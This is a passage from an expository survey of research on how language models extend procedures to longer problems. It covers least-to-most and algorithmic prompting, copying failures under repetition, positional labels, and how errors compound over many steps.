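Anil and colleagues then combined the two methods in what they call few-shot fine-tuning. Several solved examples precede each training problem, so the weights change but the prompt always includes a template. On coin-flip puzzles, both short and long, this clearly beat the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on scratchpads for short puzzles also improved the model overall, but made it worse than the original on the longest ones.

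With examples in the input, the per-step error rate also stayed roughly constant throughout the scratchpad, instead of rising abruptly on long problems as it had after ordinary fine-tuning.

The examples made little difference on the programs, where both kinds of fine-tuned model got worse in much the same way as program length increased. Anil and colleagues suggest that few-shot fine-tuning can build on length generalization the model already has, but that a skill learned during fine-tuning still fails to extend to longer problems. To check this, they put the coin puzzle into an artificial notation that the original model handled badly. After few-shot fine-tuning, the model again failed on longer puzzles, as their explanation predicts. This is only one extra test on one task, and they leave a more rigorous one to later work.

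They also conclude that models can learn some skills, including length generalization, better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even with infinite data. Every problem in that data would still be short. "Learn" also doesn't seem quite the right word, because if their explanation of the coin and program results is correct, the prompt mostly calls up a skill the model already had from pretraining.

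### Smaller problems in sequence

The last-letter puzzle is harder to extend than the coin puzzle, because the answer grows along with the question. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried having the model solve a series of smaller problems, each of which starts from the previous answer. For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car" the method goes like this:

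1. The first prompt shows how to break a short list into sublists that grow by one word at a time. The model does the same for the new list and produces "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then the full list.
2. The second prompt contains two solved examples. One works out from scratch that "think, machine" gives "ke". The other takes "ke" as known, adds the "g" of "learning" and gets "keg".
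3. The experimenters add the first sublist to the second prompt, and the model answers "mn".
4. They add that question and its answer to the prompt, followed by the next sublist. The model starts from "mn", adds the "w" of "widow" and gets "mnw".
5. They repeat this with the full list, and the model gives the final answer, "mnwr".

The second prompt demonstrates a recursion, with a starting case and a rule for getting from one case to the next. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that used the same two lists but produced "keg" by finding all three letters from scratch. They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, on 500 lists of each length.

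| Prompt | 4 words | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chain of thought, same 2 lists | 84.2% | 69.2% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| Chain of thought, 8 lists | 91.0% | 79.8% | 56.8% | 46.8% | 38.4% |
| Least-to-most, 2 lists | 94.0% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 74.0% |

Extra examples improved chain-of-thought prompting a little but left it far behind least-to-most prompting, even though the eight-list prompt was more than four times as long as the least-to-most one. The choice of model mattered more. Even with least-to-most prompting and four examples, the older code-davinci-001 scored 19.6% on four-word lists and 0.1% on twelve-word lists.

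The failed solutions that Zhou and colleagues print help explain why chain-of-thought prompting did worse on longer lists. In one, the model extended the template correctly, writing a sentence for each of eight words that gave its last letter (g, s, d, c, s, d, y and e). It then joined the letters as "gsdcsyde", with two of them swapped. The error came in the final step, which joins all the letters at once and so grows with the list. In another failure, the model joined n, e, s and n as "ness" instead of "nesn", perhaps because "ness" is a common word ending and "nesn" is uncommon in English text.

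Least-to-most prompting replaces the one large join with a series of small ones, but the model still has to copy out a growing string each time, and most of the remaining errors occurred during these joins. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures on twelve-word lists. In 19 of them the model dropped or added a letter during a join, and in the other it got a last letter wrong.

The method also does some of the work for the model. The model splits the list into sublists itself, and did so perfectly for lists of up to twelve words. The experimenters then choose each question, give the model its previous answer and stop when the sublists run out. The 74% is therefore good evidence that the model could apply the rule to a longer string than any in the examples, but weaker evidence that it could have carried out the whole procedure alone.

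### Commands and word problems

The largest gain came on SCAN, a test of translating simple English commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the version called the length split, the correct answers in the test set are longer than those in the training set, and ordinary neural networks do badly. Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 examples of how to break a command into parts and 14 of how to translate commands into actions, and did no training on SCAN.

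For "look around right thrice and walk", the model first lists four smaller commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". It then translates them in order. "Look right" is a turn and a look, "look around right" repeats that pair four times, and "thrice" repeats the result three times. The full command takes 25 actions, but each step requires little more than adding a multiplication sign and a number to the previous answer.

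| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translation examples, so it also showed the model what each word means. But it lacked the breakdown into parts, and without that the written steps did not help. Two features of the test made it easier for all three methods. The 14 examples were meant to cover every word and construction in SCAN, and the models could write "LOOK" * 2 instead of LOOK LOOK, leaving a script to expand the expression. This shorthand kept long answers short, but it was probably not essential, since Zhou and colleagues also found that a prompted model could expand such expressions with 99.7% accuracy.

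Least-to-most prompting helped much less on grade-school word problems. With a prompt containing a single two-step example, it scored 45.2% on problems that need at least five steps, compared with 39.1% for chain of thought. On two-step problems it scored slightly lower than chain of thought, at 74.5% against 76.7%. A list of words or a SCAN command breaks up in an obvious way, but most of the difficulty of a word problem is working out how to break it up. Zhou and colleagues report that when a person supplied the right breakdown, the model could solve almost all the word problems it had previously failed. They also found that a prompt for breaking up one kind of problem did not work well for another.

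### How closely the examples must fit

If models pick up templates from short examples and extend them freely, stronger models should extend them further. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their main task was Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs in which the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the given order. The worked examples had stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

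Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts of different breadth. The broadest just added "let's think step by step" to the question. The next, which would suit any planning task, annotated each move with the situation before it, the reason the rules allowed it and the situation after it. A third taught a method for every Blocksworld problem: take all the stacks apart, then build the ones the goal asks for. The stacking prompt taught only how to build one stack from blocks on the table. The models' scores on 261 problems of that simplest kind were as follows:

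| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Annotated moves, for any planning task | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Take apart and rebuild, for any Blocksworld task | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking only | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

These figures are averages over all stack heights. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, and written steps stopped helping beyond a handful of blocks. A conventional planning program solved every problem. Stechly and colleagues conclude from this that the models match patterns and do not learn general procedures from the examples.

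They also argue that written steps help only when the prompt is very specific to the problem, and say that only the narrowest prompt came near GPT-4's 59.3%. Their own figures are less clear-cut. With the method for all Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 scored 51.3%, GPT-4-Turbo scored within four points of its result with the stacking prompt, and Claude 3 Opus scored much higher than it did with the stacking prompt. Their case is stronger when each prompt is tested on the full range of problems it was written for. In those tests, written steps brought no meaningful gain except on the narrowest kinds of problem.

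Whether a prompt shows how to choose the next move may matter as much as breadth. Both successful prompts show this, but the annotated moves show only how to check that a plan is legal. Algorithmic prompts go further by spelling out every rule of a procedure.

The steep fall in GPT-4's accuracy as stacks get taller still counts against the idea that models can extend any template. Stacking repeats the same pair of moves for each block, so it is about as repetitive as flipping a coin, and GPT-4 is a much stronger model than LaMDA. One possible reason for the fall is that the model has to work out where to start in Blocksworld, while a coin puzzle lists the flips in the order the solution needs them.

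### The same puzzles on GPT-4-Turbo

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on much longer versions of the two puzzles from 2022, using the original prompts where they could. On coin flips, the model was perfect up to four people and made occasional mistakes after that. Its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people, whereas LaMDA 137B had scored 74.5% with four. The prompt used the layout that counts the flips, so a strong enough model evidently doesn't need to write the coin's state after each flip to do well on problems much longer than the examples.

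Last letters went much worse, and accuracy on long lists fell back to about the level of direct answers. The averages over all the lengths show how little the examples themselves contributed:

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 95.7% | 52.5% |
| Worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Worked examples with incorrect steps | 96.8% | 48.2% |

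GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well with no examples, or with wrong ones, as it did with correct ones, so it can hardly have learned the procedure from the prompt. It must already have known roughly what to do and needed the prompt only to get it to write out the steps. If so, we can infer little from the length of the examples about which lengths were new to the model, and the problem length at which it starts to fail depends more on its pretraining and the task than on the prompt.

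On the longer last-letter problems, models that wrote out a chain of thought gave answers with the right letters but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that written steps change the style of a model's output without giving it a procedure. The failures of code-davinci-002 suggest a narrower explanation, that the model finds each letter correctly but makes a mistake when it joins the long list of letters at the end.

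The model was weaker still on unfamiliar versions of the puzzle. With worked examples, it averaged 27% when asked for the last vowel of each word, and 26% when asked to take one letter from each word, moving one place further in each time. Both results are consistent with it relying on familiar forms of the task. But letters inside a word are also harder to identify for a model that processes whole words, or large pieces of them, as single tokens.

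In the last task Stechly and colleagues set, the model had to simplify expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), where every intermediate result is a number from 1 to 9. Only 118 operations can occur in such expressions, and GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all of them right when tested on each one. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions and averaged 50.4% over all lengths. Stechly and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors cannot be the cause and that the model had failed to learn the algorithm from the examples.

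The 118 questions show that the model could do the arithmetic. In a long expression, it also had to find the innermost bracket, put the result in the right place and copy everything else unchanged. It could get any of these steps wrong while doing every calculation correctly.

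## Steps that leave out rules and positions

A worked solution can be correct in every line and still not show how to solve the next problem. A line may show that a column carries 1 without showing which rule decides when to carry. It may also leave out which symbol to read next, which a person can see on the page but a model has to find through attention. In the second half of 2022, two groups of researchers worked on these gaps by writing out far more than an ordinary scratchpad contains. Both got models to add numbers several times longer than those in the examples.

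### The carries in 182 + 376

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, use the sum 182 + 376 to show how little a scratchpad reveals about carrying. (They are a different team from the one that introduced least-to-most prompting.) The scratchpad for this sum has a carry from the tens column and none from the other two. Anyone who knows addition will see why, since only the tens column comes to more than 9. But other rules fit all three columns just as well:

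| Column | Digits | Carry | Total over 9? | One digit odd, one even? | Upper digit larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 and 6 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Tens | 8 and 7 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds | 1 and 3 | 0 | No | No | No |

A rule that always carries from the tens column and never from any other would fit too. (One of the false rules that Zhou, Nova and colleagues suggest, that two even digits carry 1, does not fit, because 2 and 6 carry nothing.)

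More examples leave fewer possible rules, but a prompt has room for only a few examples. The addition prompts in the paper use three solved sums, 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, which have 11 columns in total. Those columns rule out all the false rules above, but they still fit the rule "carry 1 if the digit you write down is 0 or 5". That rule fails on 8 + 8, where the digit is 6 and you still need to carry 1.

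Fine-tuning makes false rules of this kind much less likely, because Nye and colleagues' 100,000 training sums would contain every pair of digits many times. A prompted model must have learned the right rule in pretraining and must infer from the examples that it applies. Zhou, Nova and colleagues argue that we cannot rely on current models to do this.

### Writing the rule into every step

Their solution was the algorithmic prompt, a few-shot prompt whose examples spell out every rule and every operation. They compared it with an ordinary scratchpad and a more detailed one. For the units column of 128 + 367, the main difference between the three is how they show the carry:

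| Prompt | Text for 8 + 7 |
|---|---|
| Scratchpad | `1 2 + 3 6 , 5 C: 1` |
| Detailed scratchpad | `8 + 7 + 0 = 1 5 , A->5 , C->1` |
| Algorithmic prompt | `8+7+0=15, 15>10, 15%10=5` and then `(15-5)/10=1, C[2]=1` |

The % sign gives the remainder after division, so 15%10 is 5, the digit to write down. Subtracting that digit from the total and dividing by 10 gives the carry. The same formula works in every column, and the model writes it out each time. At each step, the model also writes the length of each number and the digits still to be added.

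The model was Codex, in the version called code-davinci-002 that also did best with least-to-most prompting. The three examples had answers of up to 5 digits, and the test sums had answers of up to 19. Beyond that length the written steps began to outgrow the 8,000 tokens that the model could take in. Zhou, Nova and colleagues also wrote algorithmic prompts for three other tasks and compared each with the best baseline they had. At the lengths they chose for the comparison, the scores were:

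| Task | Longest answer or list in prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% (answers only) |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% (answers only) |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% (chain of thought) |
| Parity | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% (chance) |

The addition and parity results are the best evidence of length generalization. On parity, accuracy was still around 80% for lists of up to 30 bits, whereas accuracy with the other prompts had fallen to chance by about 5 bits. The multiplication test went only one digit beyond the examples, and one of the two factors was always below 1,000. The model also multiplied single digits by numbers of up to three digits without writing out the steps, because it could already do that fairly well.

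Subtraction is hard for a method that works from right to left, because the final digits depend on which number is larger. For example, the last two columns of 43 − 250 and 543 − 250 contain the same digits, but the answers are −207 and 293. The subtraction procedure that Zhou, Nova and colleagues taught the model takes about twice as many steps as addition.

The algorithmic prompt is much longer than an ordinary one, so the extra text alone might have helped. To check, the researchers filled a prompt of the same length with additions and subtractions that were solved without steps. It did no better than a prompt with six such examples.

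They also tried a prompt that stated the rules of column addition in general terms, including when to carry, but had no worked examples. Accuracy fell as the sums grew longer. That prompt stated the carry rule clearly, so ambiguity about the rule cannot fully explain the errors. The model seems to have needed the rule in the steps themselves, where it could apply the same formula repeatedly.

### Why the ordinary scratchpad did badly as a prompt

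The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues had used successfully for fine-tuning did extremely badly as a prompt. Zhou, Nova and colleagues suggest that its rigid layout steered the model away from memorized answers without making the rules clear enough for it to use instead. A prompt that gives only answers lets the model add in whatever way it learned in pretraining, while a scratchpad requires it to write unfamiliar text and work out what every symbol means from three examples.

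The detailed scratchpad, which shows the addition in each column, did much better. Zhou, Nova and colleagues also tried separating the digits with commas instead of spaces, because they had noticed that Codex handled commas better. Commas don't clarify the carry rule, so if they help, some of the errors with the scratchpad came from how the model processed the digits.

Two further tests each removed one feature from the algorithmic prompt. Leaving out the formula for the carry lowered accuracy substantially, and so did changing how the model found its digits. With the full prompt, the model copied the remaining digits into each step and always took the last one, whereas with the altered prompt it had to find, for example, the third digit of the original number, then the second, then the first. The rules of addition were equally clear in both, so the second drop must come from the difficulty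 of finding a digit by its position.

### Examples with mistakes in them

A model that can already add might follow only the prompt's layout and not its rules. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested this by putting mistakes in the examples. They changed the second digit in the calculation but left everything else alone, including the correct final answers, so the units column of 128 + 367 read `8+6+0=15` instead of `8+7+0=15`.

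Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained such mistakes and dropped to nearly zero when all of them did. Zhou, Nova and colleagues conclude that the model was following the algorithm in the prompt and not just imitating its format. On the coin puzzles of Stechly and colleagues, however, GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well with examples whose steps were incorrect as with correct ones.

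The near-zero score rules out the idea that Codex took only the layout from the prompt, because a model doing that would have written the correct digits and reached the correct answers. But the score does not show that Codex followed the prompt exactly. In the units and tens columns of 128 + 367, the altered digit is one too small and the total is still right, so a model that copied this pattern faithfully would also have answered correctly. The false equations may have disrupted its arithmetic. A stronger test would teach a consistent but unfamiliar rule, such as carrying at 8 instead of 10, and check whether the model's answers changed to match.

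The addition prompt specified which familiar operations to use and in what order, but the model cannot have learned to add from the prompt alone. The 11 columns in the examples cover only 10 of the 200 basic sums that column addition requires, so the model must have already known most of the others. It also relied on its knowledge of words. The prompt still worked fairly well when Zhou, Nova and colleagues removed most of the ordinary language but kept the keywords "Len" and "Max", for length and maximum. Accuracy fell further when they replaced those keywords with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO", and it fell a lot when they used "Str" and "Min", which usually refer to other operations.

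The model does seem to have reached its answers through the written steps. In every sum it got right, all the intermediate steps were also right.

### The mistakes that remained

Zhou, Nova and colleagues then checked which operations had gone wrong in the model's failed additions. A failed sum could contain several kinds of mistake.

| Operation | Share of failed sums with a mistake in it |
|---|---|
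| Copying the remaining digits of the second number | 53.8% |
| Counting the digits of the second number | 24.4% |
| Copying the digits of the answer so far | 21.8% |
| Splitting the second number into separate digits | 20.5% |
| Working out the new carry | 5.1% |
| Adding the two digits and the carry | 0% |

Most of the model's errors came from copying and splitting lists of digits. It never added a column incorrectly and rarely got a carry wrong. The errors tended to come early in the solution, when the lists were longest, rather than in the late steps that went beyond the number of steps in the examples. Similarly, Anil and colleagues had found that their fine-tuned parity models made mistakes even in the first few steps of a long problem.

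Copying everything into each step had an advantage, though, because the model could continue from the latest step without the earlier text. For tasks that outgrew the context, such as adding several numbers together, Zhou, Nova and colleagues sometimes kept only the last completed step, put it after the original prompt and question, and let the model continue. This allowed the model to finish a good share of the unfinished problems.

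Zhou, Nova and colleagues also used the addition prompt as a calculator for word problems with large numbers. One copy of the model worked out what to add, and a second copy, given the addition prompt, did the adding. On 50 problems, the share of correct additions rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of problems that the first copy set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%. They blame the special markers it had to write to call the second copy.

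### Losing the place in a repeated number

Three months earlier, Qian, Wang and colleagues had studied copying separately in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022). Copying a number requires no arithmetic, so a model can go wrong only by losing its place or stopping at the wrong time.

Given a prompt with four examples of copied numbers, none longer than five digits, GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly. When the number was a single digit repeated many times, it failed beyond about 30 digits, even though two of the four examples were numbers of that kind. A smaller model, T5 with 220 million parameters, was fine-tuned on 2,000 random numbers of up to five digits. It copied random numbers well up to seven digits, but got only 78% of five-digit repeated-digit numbers right, even though it had trained on numbers of that length.

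The few mistakes that T5 made on seven-digit random numbers suggest the cause, because they all involved repeated stretches of digits, which the model shortened or extended. In one case it turned 6 0 6 0 6 5 into 6 0 6 5.

Qian and colleagues suspected that transformers copy by matching patterns, which works only while the most recent digits identify a unique place in the original. Suppose a model is copying 3 9 4 1 7 and has written 3 9 4. It can find "9 4" in the original and write the digit that follows, without knowing that it needs the fourth digit. In 6 0 6 0 6 5, the pair "0 6" occurs twice, followed once by 0 and once by 5, and a model that picks the wrong one will skip or repeat two digits. In 7 7 7 7 7, every pair is the same, so the model can't use matching to work out how many digits it has copied.

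The same weakness could explain some of the trouble with parity. A string of 40 bits contains 38 overlapping groups of three bits, but only eight different groups are possible, so most of the 38 must repeat an earlier one. A model that finds its place by matching recent bits will often continue from the wrong place in the string.

Training on longer repeated numbers did not fully fix the problem. When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on repeated numbers of up to 80 digits, it still made mistakes within that range. Repetition can therefore cause failures even at lengths the model was trained on.

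Reversing a list was harder for the models than copying it. In a copied list, each item is the same distance from its original, but in a reversed list the distance grows with every item. GPT-3 did not do well beyond about 20 items, and the models often wrote only part of a long list.

Later models still have trouble with repetition. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested whether models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could copy strings made from two symbols, and all of them failed on a substantial fraction. In one test, the researchers made each 1,000-symbol string by repeating a short block, then flipping some symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the worse the models did. Since the strings were all the same length, repetition must have caused the decline.

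Wen and colleagues also examined attention in a small transformer they had trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. It attended partly to the markers around the string, which could help it work out positions, and partly to places where the surrounding symbols looked similar. On a string it copied wrongly, its last layer attended to the right symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. This fits Qian and colleagues' suspicion, although the model seems to have combined pattern matching with some use of position.

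Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, tested leading models on strings of up to 3,000 letters. They likewise found that the models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too much or too little when the letters repeated. Asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early and sometimes wrote nothing. Its reasoning was turned off, so it could not count the letters first. But Guo and colleagues also trained small transformers specifically to copy, using strings of up to 2,000 letters that included many repeats. On strings of one repeated letter near that length, none of the five standard ways of handling position averaged above 26%.

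### A label for every digit

Qian and colleagues tried labeling each of several identical items with a different letter, writing 2 2 2 as A 2 B 2 C 2 or, with the letters in random order, as E 2 X 2 J 2. A model that is good at matching text can then find a position by looking for its label.

They compared this with DeBERTa, a transformer that represents each token's content and position separately, which in principle lets it handle position better than T5 without labels in the text. On copying repeated digits, DeBERTa and the labelled T5 both reached 100% on the training lengths of one to five digits. On longer inputs, DeBERTa failed, while T5 did much better with labels than without them, though not as well as prompted GPT-3. On addition, DeBERTa scored close to 100% within the training lengths and zero outside them, with or without written steps.

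The most elaborate labels were for addition. For the units column of 12 + 25, for example, the T5 model had to write:

`S[A] 2 + T[A] 5 + Z[A] 0 = R[A] 7, Z[B] 0`

S and T stand for the two numbers, Z for the carry and R for the result, and the letter in brackets gives the column. Each digit the model uses has a label showing where it came from, which also makes the order of the columns clear.

T5 trained on these steps scored 100% when adding numbers of one to five digits and 0% on numbers of six to ten digits. When Qian and colleagues extended the training to ten digits, the model again solved sums of the lengths it had seen and failed on longer ones. In one six-digit sum, it added five columns, skipped the sixth and went straight to the result.

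The model had evidently learned that sums end after at most five columns, as they did in every training example. The labels may have contributed. If the letters always start from A, as in the printed example, the label F appears in five-digit training sums only on the final carry. The model would then never have seen two digits labelled F or a step that added them, and a label helps a model find a digit only if the model has learned to use that label.

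The 0% score is therefore evidence against one set of labels and one way of training with them, not against labels in general. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) describes transformers that generalized to longer parity and addition problems when given labels, or a layout that removed the need to look up positions. Much like Qian and colleagues, it attributes the difficulty to attention, which is good at finding a token by its content and poor at finding it by its place in the text. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to make more labels available as the problem grows.

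### A cursor and an adding program

Since labels did not solve the problem, Qian and colleagues moved more of the work outside the model. They first let GPT-3 call programs that split numbers into digits, added digits and combined results. When the model wrote a call to the adding program, the program's answer went into the text and the model continued from there. GPT-3 did much better on long sums with these programs, but accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. The programs calculated correctly, but the model sometimes gave them the wrong digits.

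In their final method, which they call a tutor, the model does not choose digits at all. It writes instructions for a cursor, much as a teacher might move a finger across a sum on the blackboard. For 11 + 25, the whole solution is as follows:

| Text | What happens |
|---|---|
| `lmov` | The cursor moves left to the units column. |
| `end=F` | A check finds that there are still digits to add. |
| `add` | A program adds 1, 5 and the carry of 0, writes 6 and updates the carry. |
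| `lmov, end=F, add` | The cursor moves to the tens column, and the program adds 1, 2 and the carry and writes 3. |
| `lmov, end=T` | The cursor moves past the last column, and the solution ends. |

For copying, the cursor moves right and the model writes `cpy` in place of `add`. For reversing a list, it moves left and copies.

Qian and colleagues gave the models 15 examples with up to five digits or items, as a prompt for GPT-3 and as training data for T5. Both models scored 100% at every length tested, up to 80 digits for copying, 30 digits for addition and 30 items for reversing. Repeated digits no longer affected accuracy.

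### How much of the 100% belongs to the model

The program does all the arithmetic, stores the carry, and puts each new digit in the answer, while the cursor marks the current position. The model would write the same text for 11 + 25 as for 99 + 99 or any other pair of two-digit numbers, so it does not have to read the digits.

The model still has to repeat a short cycle of move, check and act, and stop when the check gives T. How hard this is depends on where the T comes from. If the model had to decide for itself when the digits ran out, it would need to keep track of its position in up to 80 identical digits, which GPT-3 could not do before. Qian and colleagues describe the check as an operation on the cursor and assume that it works, so the answer presumably comes from outside the model. In that case, a program of a few lines could do the model's part.

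They defend their method by comparing it to a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, in which a small control unit moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The defence has some merit, since a control unit can be very simple and adding on paper is not cheating. But the symbol that a Turing machine's control unit reads determines what it does next, whereas in the tutor's addition the model only has to respond to whether the digits have run out.

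The comparison with the callable programs is more informative than the perfect score because a program does the adding in both methods. Accuracy fell with length when GPT-3 chose the digits to add, but not when a cursor chose them. The missing test is to have the cursor find the digits and the model add them. Other results suggest that the model would do well. Codex, with the algorithmic prompt, never added a column wrongly in the sums that Zhou, Nova and colleagues checked, and Anil and colleagues' parity model was perfect on longer strings when they hid every bit except the two it needed.

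T5 did little of the work itself, but what it learned to do extended beyond its training examples. It was trained on at most five cycles, and with the tutor it continued for 80 and stopped in the right place. With labels instead of a cursor, it had stopped after five columns of a six-digit sum. The tutor indicated at every step whether to continue, so T5 did not have to rely on the lengths in its training examples.

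## Small errors over many steps

A model that has learned a general procedure can still fail on long problems, because one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. A simple probability calculation shows how much of the drop in accuracy on longer problems such mistakes could explain.

### The chance of a faultless solution

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at another, and that the model never repairs a slip. The chance that the first two steps are both right is then p × p, and the chance that all n steps are right is

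A(n) = p<sup>n</sup>.

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps solves 82% of 20-step problems but only 37% of 100-step problems. If it makes an error on 0.1% of steps, it solves 90% of 100-step problems.

The formula also gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is n = ln s / ln p. For s = 50%, that is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. They point out that an improvement that looks trivial on a single step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to draw a gloomier conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model is one that builds its text token by token.)

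With the algorithmic prompt, Codex solved 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers. If each digit counts as one step, p is about 0.995, and the formula gives a projected accuracy of 59% for 100-digit answers. A model could therefore use a correct method for addition, make an error in only about one column in 190, and still get about two in five of the 100-digit sums wrong.

The projection depends heavily on what counts as a step. In that format, the model copies out all the remaining digits at every column, so it copies about 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 digits of each number for a 19-digit sum, and about 5,050 for a 100-digit sum. If all the errors come from copying and every copied digit is equally likely to be wrong, the same 90.5% at 19 digits projects to only 7% at 100 digits.

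The error counts that Zhou, Nova and colleagues published imply that the model solved 96.1% of all the test sums, which had answers of 2 to 19 digits. A fixed risk of error per column, set to match the score on 19-digit answers, would give 94.7%, and a fixed risk per copied digit would give 96.2%. The risk per copied digit fits better, but the 19-digit score comes from only about 100 sums, so the difference could be due to chance.

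Stronger evidence is that most first errors came early in the solution, when the lists of digits were longest. A fixed risk per column would have spread them almost evenly. So the model's error rate per column rose with the length of the sum, but this doesn't mean that its rule for adding stopped working, because each column of a longer sum gave it more to copy.

### A steady rate and a sudden rise

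The error rate can also jump because the model has learned something that works only at the lengths it saw in training. Imagine two models trained on problems of up to 20 steps. Model A gets 99% of steps right at every length. Model B gets 99.9% right on problems within the training range, but only 90% on longer ones.

| Problem length | A: all steps right | A: first five right | B: all steps right | B: first five right |
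|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 20 steps | 82% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 30 steps | 74% | 95% | 4% | 59% |
| 40 steps | 67% | 95% | 1% | 59% |

Model A's success rate falls by about a tenth of its current value for every ten extra steps, with no sudden drop at 20. Model B does better at the training lengths but fails abruptly just beyond them. Scoring each step separately makes the difference clearer, because a model that runs the same procedure on 10-step and 40-step problems should do no worse on the first five steps of the longer ones. Only a sudden rise in errors like model B's suggests that the learned rule does not extend to longer problems.

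Some published curves look like model A's. One comes from Zhou, Schärli and colleagues' last-letter tests of least-to-most prompting. Suppose code-davinci-002 always got the starting list of two words right and had a 3% chance of error on each further word.

| Words in list | Predicted with a 3% risk per added word | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 83.0% |
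| 10 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The fit is very close for a model with one adjustable number. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did much worse on long lists, but its success rate also fell at a fairly steady rate, by about 11% of its previous value with each extra word, with no sign of a sudden collapse at any length.

The curve for PaLM 540B on the same puzzle bends too sharply for a steady error rate, since its successes fell by about 5% with the third word and by about a third with the fourth. But the copying example shows that a curve can also bend because the steps get bigger, so an accuracy curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

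Anil and colleagues scored the steps separately and found both patterns. After ordinary fine-tuning, their parity models behaved like model B, with errors rising abruptly beyond the training lengths. A LaMDA model fine-tuned with solved examples in its input made errors at a roughly constant rate, like model A.

The model with the steady rate worked on coin puzzles with labelled flips, while the step scores that Anil and colleagues plot for ordinary fine-tuning come from strings of bits without labels. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from the labels rather than the solved examples.

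### Theorems about error growth

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) formalized the compounding of errors in two theorems, alongside experiments on multiplication and puzzles. In both theorems, ε is the chance that the model gets one operation wrong.

One theorem covers n separate uses of the same operation, followed by a step that combines the results. Long multiplication works this way, since it multiplies one number by each digit of the other and then adds up the rows. The theorem assumes that the errors are independent, that the model combines the results perfectly, and that wrong rows give the right total with a chance below some small number c. The chance of a right answer is then less than

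c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>,

which falls exponentially towards c as n grows. (The main text says that the chance of *failure* "decreases exponentially", evidently a slip.)

The other theorem covers an operation that the model applies again and again to its own last result. Here c is the greatest chance that a step turns a wrong intermediate result into a right one. After n steps, the result can be right in two ways. Either the previous result was right and the model made no error, or the previous result was wrong and the model recovered. If s<sub>n</sub> is the chance that the result is right after n steps, then

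s<sub>n</sub> ≤ (1 − ε)s<sub>n−1</sub> + c(1 − s<sub>n−1</sub>).

Applying this repeatedly gives a ceiling on the probability of success that approaches c/(c + ε) as problems get longer. If c is zero, the ceiling is p<sup>n</sup>, with p = 1 − ε. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually much smaller than ε, because an operation with many possible results will seldom produce the right one by chance. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the ceiling for long problems is about 1%. They conclude that transformers may be inherently limited on tasks with many steps.

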